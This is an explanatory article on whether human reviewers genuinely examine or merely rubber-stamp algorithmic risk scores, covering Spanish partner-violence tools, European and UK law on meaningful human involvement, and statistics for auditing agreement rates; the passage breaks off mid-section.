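# Do people really review algorithmic recommendations? The evidence on rubber-stamping and genuine oversight

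## What it means for a person to review an algorithm's recommendation

Many public bodies and companies use software to recommend a decision about a person and then require an employee to approve it. Judges see risk scores before they set bail, child protection workers see them before they open an investigation, and doctors see suggested diagnoses. The recommendation can be a score, a risk level or a proposed decision. The reviewer is the person who makes the final decision and may accept or change the recommendation. An override is a recorded decision that departs from it. Researchers, regulators and courts disagree about whether reviewers really check what they approve.

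Under *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) of Spain's Ministry of the Interior, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire in VioGén-2, the national system for such cases. The officer marks each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know", after trying to check the woman's account against sources such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself. The software then assigns a risk level (low, medium, high or extreme). The officer can keep that level, or raise it if something outside the listed indicators makes that necessary for the woman's protection, but cannot lower it. Each level brings compulsory police measures, and the officer has to finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station.

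According to the ministry's text, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. When the level appears on the screen, the officer could examine it carefully before confirming it, or just click.

### How software arrives at a risk level

The arithmetic is often simple. Each item on the form has a number of points, the software adds up the points for the items that apply, and thresholds cut the total into levels:

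S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not, and w is the item's weight. In the *Intimate Partner Physical Injury Risk Assessment Tool*, a US military form, every weight is 1, so the interviewer just counts the items marked "yes". A count of 0 or 1 means low-to-moderate risk, 2 to 7 means high risk, and 8 or more means very high risk.

*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) traces the origin of the weights and thresholds in the EPV, a scale that police in the Basque Country use to assess partner violence cases. Its developers, a team of clinical psychologists, started with 1,081 men whose partners had reported them in 2005 and 2006. Police sorted the men into 269 severe and 812 less severe cases. The psychologists then tested 58 interview items and kept the 20 that best separated the two groups. Each item originally counted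 one point, but a 2010 revision introduced graded points.

The developers set the threshold for high risk at 10, where the scale caught 48% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 81% of the others. A threshold of 8 would have caught 65% of the severe cases but cleared only 65% of the others. A threshold of 12 would have caught just 29% of the severe cases, with few false alarms. Someone had to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more severe cases, which statistics alone couldn't settle. A reviewer who sees only "low" or "high" relies on that decision, usually without knowing it.

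VioGén follows the same general scheme, giving more weight to the items that research has linked most closely to repeat violence, although its developers have not disclosed the formula. More elaborate tools replace the points with a statistical model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines one such tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its two models use administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call to the child abuse hotline. The software ranks each probability and converts it into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the ranking. A 20 therefore means that the estimate is among the highest, not that the outcome is nearly certain.

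Whatever the method, the result describes a group of similar cases. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), a study of an earlier VioGén form, followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, and police recorded a new incident in 14.3% of them. The form had flagged 79% of the cases in which violence recurred and cleared 35% of those in which it did not. Those rates imply that about 17 in every 100 women the form flagged suffered a new recorded incident, compared with about 9 in every 100 it cleared. That difference is useful when a police force decides where to send its patrols, but an officer assessing one flagged woman cannot tell from the risk level alone whether she will suffer a new incident.

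A low EPV score means low risk compared with other men who have been reported to the police. Valdivia and colleagues worry that judges read it as almost no risk at all. The Spanish ministry had a similar problem with its old lowest risk level, "not appreciated", and abolished it in the 2025 protocol, partly because some women rated at that level went on to suffer serious assaults.

The answers that go into the sum are also less reliable than the total suggests, and they involve human judgement well before anyone reviews the result. One EPV item is "very intense jealousy", which police ticked for 77% of the severe cases and 56% of the others. Two officers could easily disagree about what counts as "very intense". In Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, over 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the VioGén questionnaire, which many victims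 answer while in shock.

### Three ways to divide the decision

A good way to tell review arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Sometimes the person has to make the decision, with the score as one input. Call workers in Allegheny County have the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, and nobody expects them to follow the score every time. The score measures certain long-run risks, and a worker may reasonably give more weight to what the caller has just described or to an investigation that closed last month.

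In other systems the recommendation takes effect unless the reviewer acts. In VioGén-2, the computed level stands until an officer raises it. The Allegheny tool only advises on most families, but its recommendation becomes the default when a child's score for removal from home reaches 18. The software then labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

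In the most automated arrangement, software decides every ordinary case and a person steps in only for exceptions, such as when somebody complains. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found twelve that give people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision. The weakness of this right is that someone already harmed by a bad decision has to know about it and use it.

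A person can have formal authority over a decision but defer to an algorithm in practice. A Basque judge has full authority over a protection order and receives the EPV score as one document among others. Some of these judges must decide within an hour, and under that pressure they can easily treat the score as the default, even though it is officially advice.

### Rubber-stamping and genuine review

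Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without examining it in a way that could have led to a different decision. In a genuine review, the person examining the recommendation has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result, and does change it when there is good reason.

Suppose two officers each see a computed risk level of "medium". One confirms it at once. The other calls a neighbour, looks up the man's earlier convictions, considers raising the level, and concludes that medium is right. Both files will list medium as the computed level and the final level. The agreement rate, which is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, therefore doesn't distinguish between the two officers' approaches. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which Spanish officers kept the automatic result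 95% of the time, which could reflect either approach.

Valdivia and colleagues describe a case of genuine review. In 2018 a woman they call María reported her ex-husband to the Basque police. Her EPV score came out low because he had not threatened to kill her and she did not think her life was in danger. But he was stalking her and her daughter, walking around their house and buzzing the entryphone, and the scale had no item for this. The judge read the whole report and treated the case as high risk. Human reviewers are supposed to make this kind of correction, using relevant facts that the form has no place for. Good review also requires knowing what the scores are based on, and that was still missing here. A Basque judge who spoke to the researchers had tried repeatedly to find out and failed.

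Overrides do not prove genuine review either. An officer who raises every risk level by one step to avoid blame will override constantly without examining any case. A real correction can also leave no override on record. Spanish officers may redo the questionnaire as often as necessary before the file goes to court, and the file includes only the last version. An officer who doubts the risk level could change a "don't know" answer, get a different level and confirm it, and the final record would show agreement with the algorithm.

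### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can fail by relying on an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate than one's own judgement.

Research on automation bias began largely with aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, reports an early experiment that Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes more fully. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and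 map never were.

On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students made an average of 3.92 commission errors by following these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses to 84, so an aid can improve average performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes.

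The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so too much trust in machines does not easily explain this result. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the word "over-reliance" because it implies a cause, and the usual remedies for that cause, such as training, may not address the actual one.

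The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. The model was clearly more accurate, with forecasts that correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the humans' forecasts. Yet people who had seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it, even those who had seen it outperform them. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced their confidence in it, while seeing a human make larger mistakes did not reliably reduce their confidence in the human.

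Later writers often cited this paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out that the earlier paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. They also reported that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Most work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a careful person could in principle find the right answer. Work on aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where even the best method will often be wrong. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that never failed. A police officer judging the risk of another assault has no such gauge, so neither experiment's results apply directly to police work.

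### Why it matters whether the review is real

Institutions are often allowed to use the software only because a person reviews its recommendations. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts re-arrest, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. Officials in Allegheny County have defended their tool by saying that workers are free to depart from it. If people have this discretion only in name, the justification fails, because the safeguard that led the public to accept the tool does not exist.

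The reviewer also takes the blame. Green describes the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that human oversight mostly fails and shifts responsibility from the people who choose a system to the people who have to operate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues are more hopeful about what reviewers can do. The disagreement is largely empirical, and one can test any particular review in five steps:

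1. Check whether the reviewer has the power to change the result, and in which direction. A Spanish officer who thinks a computed level is too high has no power to lower it, so for that kind of error the approval is a formality by design.
2. Check whether the reviewer has information beyond the recommendation, enough time to use it, and the competence to judge it.
3. Look at the record of agreement and overrides, including the reasons that reviewers give.
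4. Find out what reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong. The error-catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject; in Skitka's experiment it was about 35% for the false instructions. The needless-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Both are necessary, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.
5. Compare the results of overrides with what would have happened if the recommendation had stood.

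The fourth step requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. A bad outcome does not prove that a recommendation was wrong, since some women correctly assigned a low risk level will still be assaulted again. One method is the planted error, in which a tester puts a recommendation known to be wrong among real cases to see whether reviewers notice it. Another is independent reassessment, in which someone who has not seen the recommendation, or is not bound by it, judges the same case.

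## What the law counts as real human involvement

Courts and regulators judge human involvement by what power the reviewers had, what they knew and what they did with the case, not by the share of errors they caught. They generally expect the organisation to prove these things. Under EU law a rubber-stamped decision may be unlawful, while in the UK it mostly brings extra duties towards the person concerned.

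### Article 22 and token review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Even if nobody complains, such a decision is unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

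A person who takes part before a decision is made can keep it outside Article 22, because the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision, it must let the affected person obtain human intervention afterwards. Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company escape the prohibition by paying an employee to click "approve" on every case.

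Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is not meaningful. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, drew similar advice from the British and European guidance. It said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the recommendation and must weigh it up and interpret it. According to a separate ICO post, the guidelines call for a "thorough assessment" when the affected person requests a review.

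The GDPR also requires organisations to show that they comply. A job description that mentions "final responsibility" proves very little, so a company that relies on its reviewers needs evidence such as training records, software permissions that let them enter a different result, and case notes showing what they looked at.

The most detailed regulatory advice is the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which draws on the EU guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the regulator's staff. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, under the version published that July, human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The Basque judge in María's case took this approach.

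### When the score is already the decision

Companies can also divide the work, so that one computes a score and another decides what to do with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

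Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, based solely on automated processing, that significantly affected the woman. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. To assess the effect, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score and it played "a determining role", the judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

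The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates it.

Under the ruling, the way people use a score matters legally. SCHUFA fell under Article 22 even though lenders were formally free to ignore its score. But the judges did not examine how bank employees handled individual files, and they put no figure on "almost all". As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about lenders' behaviour. If lenders often departed from a similar score, it could fall outside Article 22.

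The case also involved two separate organisations. A single body that both computes the score and makes the decision cannot attribute either step to a third party, so the natural question is whether its own reviewers do anything meaningful. An Amsterdam court had faced that question eight months earlier.

### What the Amsterdam judges wanted to know about Uber's reviewers

London drivers sued Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, in the Netherlands for information about the algorithms that affected their work. Uber had closed some of their accounts over alleged fraud. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Uber had an incentive to argue that its employees had made these decisions.

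Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and two members of a specialised risk team then investigated under internal protocols, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

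The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* sets out the facts that mattered. The risk team worked in Kraków, and nobody at Uber had personal contact with the drivers or heard their side before deactivating them. The judges also had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to drivers after a temporary block and used those conversations to decide whether to make it permanent. They concluded that Uber had not shown the manual investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

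WageIndicator's closing paragraph reports the opposite result, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* confirms that the judges rejected the "human in the loop" defence on the facts.

The two courts heard much the same description of the process but reached different conclusions. The lower court accepted specialist staff, protocols and a requirement that two people agree as sufficient. The appeal judges wanted signs that the process could produce a different outcome from the one the software indicated. Uber lost for lack of evidence, so the ruling does not prove that the Kraków team rubber-stamped every case. An organisation in the same position would benefit from keeping records of when its reviewers contacted people and what changed as a result.

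The Ola ruling, issued the same day, concerned, among other things, a fraud probability score the company gave its drivers. Metikoš reports that the judges largely granted the drivers' requests in the Uber and Ola cases but turned one driver down. The companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of each at an aggregated level. Ola's information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons.

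Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. He prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person formally makes it. Under the narrow reading, a company that persuades a court its human review was real escapes both the prohibition and the duty to explain, so it has an incentive to exaggerate that review.

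In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the company's largest penalty on this subject, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator concluded that there was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (*Netherlands*, 2026). Because the regulator found no reviewer at all, the fine offers little guidance on how thorough a reviewer has to be.

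### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against a finding of meaningful involvement but does not rule it out. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of case qualify.

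Failing the test now matters less than it did. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in effect since 5 February 2026, as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. An organisation may let software make most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company whose reviewers approve everything without checking is therefore at legal risk mainly if it left out the safeguards because it believed its reviews were real.

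After talking to 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many probably rely on solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Act applies the same basic test to police data but a much weaker one to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence officer who clicks "confirm" without reading anything has had that opportunity, so the decision does not count as automated, even though a police officer who did the same would not be meaningfully involved.

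In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO consulted on detailed criteria for human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before any real case arises. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as requiring reviewers to have real authority to override the output and to understand what it is based on. The criteria could still change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance as "forthcoming" in mid-November.

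### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

People usually invoke data protection law when they question a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier, to the design and deployment of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, employment and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

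Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides recommendations for human decisions. This is a modest requirement, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. A developer could satisfy much of Article 14 with good documentation, a warning and a working override button, without showing that anyone catches errors.

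The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't require reviewers to disagree with the software a minimum number of times.

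None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, including policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Spanish police data and VioGén

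The GDPR does not cover the police when they process data to prevent or investigate crime. A separate EU directive does, and Spain implemented it through Organic Law 7/2021. Article 14 of that law prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects for people or significantly affect them, unless a statute or EU law expressly authorises the decisions. The authorisation must include safeguards, among them a right to human intervention.

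Spain's Article 14 does not define how much human involvement is enough. The Dutch regulator's draft distinguished substantive from symbolic oversight under both the police directive and the GDPR, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, and a Spanish court could well do the same. How Article 14 applies to VioGén would then depend on whether officers examine the computed risk level or merely confirm it. Their authority would also matter, because they cannot lower the level, and an overestimate can bring closer police attention to the man.

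The AI Act adds duties only if VioGén counts as AI. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, by a University of Valencia team led by Martínez Garay (2025), concluded that it does not. The team understood the Act's definition to require a system that can adapt after deployment. They thought only one of the three Spanish tools they studied met that definition: VeriPol, which police used to detect possibly false robbery reports. They finished most of their work in November 2022, before VioGén-2 existed, and warned that planned changes to VioGén could alter their conclusion about it.

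Their reading looks doubtful, because the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, which makes adaptation optional. A better argument for excluding VioGén is that an AI system must also infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's preamble leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Whether VioGén's questionnaire belongs in that group may depend on how its developers set its undisclosed weights. If VioGén is AI, it will almost certainly be high-risk, because the Act's list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim.

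### Common elements and the evidence for them

None of these rules or rulings sets a minimum override rate, so how often reviewers disagree with the software does not by itself determine whether a body has complied.

| Element | Where it appears | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU guidelines, UK draft guidance, AI Act | Written power to change the result, and software that permits it |
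| Information | EU guidelines, Dutch guidance, AI Act | Access to the full file, facts the algorithm did not use, and the system's known limits |
| Competence | EU guidelines, UK draft guidance, AI Act | Training records and relevant qualifications |
| Actual consideration | EU guidelines, Amsterdam ruling on Uber, UK Act and draft guidance | Case notes, contact with the person affected, and examples and figures of changed outcomes |
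| Numerical threshold for overrides | None; "almost all cases" in SCHUFA comes closest | Not applicable |

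## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Anyone with records of the recommendations and the final decisions can calculate an agreement rate in minutes. Interpreting the rate is harder, and the 95% reported for Spanish officers is an example.

### Where overrides come from

Every override rejects either a wrong recommendation or a correct one. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the error-catch rate and n the needless-override rate. Then:

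override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·n

The first term counts the errors that reviewers catch, and the second counts the correct recommendations that they reject. The agreement rate is whatever remains out of 100%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis on this split. The trouble is that there is one equation and three unknowns, so very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Here are three who each handle 10,000 cases and override 500 of them:

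| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who overrides at random | Reviewer who misses most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 (e = 5%) | 500 (e = 5%) | 2,000 (e = 20%) |
| Errors caught | 500 (c = 100%) | 25 (c = 5%) | 500 (c = 25%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 (n = 0) | 475 (n = 5%) | 0 (n = 0) |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 950 | 1,500 |
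| Accuracy before and after review | 95%, then 100% | 95%, then 90.5% | 80%, then 85% |

The table is based on a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. VioGén has four levels, so an officer could also replace one wrong level with another.

The random reviewer fixes 25 errors and creates 475 new ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that whenever a tool does better than a coin toss, a reviewer who cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones will, on average, get worse results by overriding some of them than by approving them all.

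The reviewer who misses most errors is harder to classify. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a formality. This reviewer arguably meets that definition by raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, but 1,500 people still get the wrong decision.

### What the rate does establish

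Each override can correct at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. Calculating this limit doesn't require reading individual case files. If a tool is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases (20%) and reviewers override it in 500 (5%), they catch at most a quarter of its errors and leave at least 1,500 uncorrected.

An agreement rate that stays near 100% is therefore a serious warning only when separate evidence shows that the tool often errs. If reviewers agree with the tool 99.5% of the time and it is wrong 20% of the time, they caught at most one in 40 of its errors. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, they could have caught half of its errors at the same agreement rate.

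The agreement rate also shows the most that review can have changed accuracy. At 95% agreement, reviewers changed only 5% of the decisions, so they can have raised or lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. Lower agreement allows a larger change in either direction. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a tool is right 70% of the time and reviewers follow 70% of its recommendations, so the final decisions could be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct.

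Low agreement doesn't prove careful review either, so an agency can't show diligence just by citing many overrides. When reviewers override more often than the tool errs, some of their overrides must be needless. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 30%, they reject a correct recommendation in at least a quarter of all cases, even if they catch every error. Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate that review is certain to do harm when the agreement rate falls below twice the tool's accuracy minus 100%. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 80% agreement.

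### Agreement by chance

When most cases fall into one category, two people can agree most of the time without examining any of them. Suppose an officer and a tool independently mark 90% of cases "low" and 10% "high". Both will mark "low" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "high" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree in 82%.

Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for agreement between raters, corrects for this:

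κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. With 95% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Researchers usually call anything above 0.6 high.

A high kappa means the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out rubber-stamping. Kappa suits raters who judge the same cases separately, whereas a reviewer has usually seen the recommendation first. An officer who confirms every level without reviewing it gets a perfect kappa of 1. If the officer in the example, whose own views are unrelated to the tool's, defers in 72% of the cases where they differ, agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.72, which is just the rate at which she defers.

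Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was only 0.04. They agreed about as often, 87% of the time, on whether a trial was of good quality, but there kappa was 0.74. The kappas differed because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and one evaluator put all 57 in that category.

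Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which never puts chance agreement above 50%. It gave 0.88 for the item on which kappa was 0.04. AC1 is a poor choice for auditing reviewers, though it may suit researchers who want to know whether their evaluators' ratings are reproducible. It comes to 0.78 even for the officer and tool whose choices are unrelated. An auditor learns more from a table of recommended levels against final levels, which shows how many "low" cases became "high" and how many "high" cases became "low".

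### Why a reviewer and a tool agree

An agreement rate includes cases in which the recommendation made no difference. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has a default decision, meaning the one she would have made without the score. If the recommendation matches her default, she simply makes that decision. If it differs, she follows it with some probability. Calling the share of matching cases m and that probability r, one can write:

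agreement rate = m + (1 − m)·r

The agreement rate tends to overstate how far a tool sways people, because it can never be lower than the share of cases in which they would have made the recommended decision without the tool. For example, a judge who would have made that decision in 95% of cases, and who never defers to the tool in the rest, has an agreement rate of 95%. The rate is the same for a judge who would have made it in only half the cases but defers to the tool in nine out of ten disagreements.

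A reviewer's decision is more likely to match the tool's when both have the same information. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the facts that a model can use from those that only the human has, such as what a social worker hears on the phone. A VioGén officer sees a risk level computed from her own answers. Unless she knows something that the form left out, she has little reason to disagree. She may agree sincerely and still be wrong, because a false or missing answer can distort both her judgment and the software's result.

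Raji and Liu also argue that r changes with circumstances. In their models, judges follow scores more as they see them in more of their cases, and less when the tool flags more people as high-risk than judges can deal with or after they see it make mistakes. An agreement rate from a pilot study may therefore be a bad guide to what happens afterwards. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the one participating judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge in that position might ignore the score to treat everyone consistently, then start relying on it once it appeared in every case.

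Reviewers can also change a recommendation before they agree with it, as Spanish officers can by redoing the questionnaire. Suppose that, in 10,000 cases, officers override 500 levels, and in another 300 they revise an answer because they doubt the level and then accept the new level. The official agreement rate would be 95%, but officers would have departed from the first computed level in 8% of cases. Researchers could detect this only if the system logged every version.

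The rules may forbid some overrides or make them harder to make. If a fifth of VioGén's levels were wrong, half of them too high and half too low, a perfect officer could correct only the ones that were too low, because officers can't lower a level. Her agreement rate would be 90%, and half of the errors would remain. In Allegheny County, a low override rate for the highest scores may be partly due to the need for a supervisor's approval.

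Disagreement is ambiguous too. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating adherence to a tool as a measure of trust in it. A child protection worker may believe the score and still have other reasons not to investigate.

### Knowing which recommendations were wrong

This arithmetic needs a value for e, which an auditor can't simply work out from outcomes when a tool predicts future events. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 women a 10% chance of a new assault, and 100 of them are assaulted. The tool was exactly right about the group, but an auditor who counted those 100 cases as wrong recommendations would blame the officers for missing errors that perhaps nobody could have spotted.

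*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might recognise, from random ones, which do not. If all of a tool's errors are random and it is more accurate than the reviewer on average, the reviewer gets the best results by agreeing with it every time. That would still not be a review, and the organisation might have no reason to pay for a reviewer.

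The recorded outcome may also be a proxy for what the reviewer cares about. Guerdan and colleagues mention tools that predict the cost of medical care instead of medical need, and re-arrest instead of reoffending. If a doctor overrides a low score for a very sick patient whose care has cost little, her decision will look wrong when checked against the cost data, even though it may well be right.

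If a judge detains a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed an offence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data used to evaluate a decision system come from that system.

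Suppose a judge overrides 500 recommendations. In 200 cases she releases someone whom the tool would have detained, and 160 of these people commit no new offence. In the other 300 she detains someone whom the tool would have released, so nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released. Even if every override is judged by its outcome, the data show only that between 160 and 460 of the 500 were right, or 32% to 92%.

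Researchers can narrow that range only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates by assuming that every kind of defendant had some chance of release, and that whether an outcome is visible depends only on recorded facts and chance, so that released and detained defendants with the same record are equally risky. The second assumption fails if the judge acts on something that is not in the record, such as a threat she heard in the courtroom. Acting on such information is one of the main reasons for having a human reviewer, so the overrides that most need checking are the hardest to check with this method.

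A related problem arises in partner violence cases, where police may learn of a new assault whatever risk level they assigned, but the level affects what happens. When an officer raises the level and patrols follow, the override looks needless in the data if no assault occurs, even though it may have prevented one. Planted errors and independent reassessment avoid much of this problem because the tester can judge decisions against a standard that does not depend on later events.

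### Measures that separate good reliance from bad

Once researchers know which recommendations were wrong, the obvious measures to report are the error-catch rate and the needless-override rate. Schemmer and colleagues think even these don't show what people would have decided without the advice. Someone who rejects wrong advice may have spotted the error, while someone who accepts it may have been going to make the same mistake anyway. They therefore have people decide both before and after seeing the advice.

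The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first decision and the advice coincide, because there is no way to tell whom the person relied on. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

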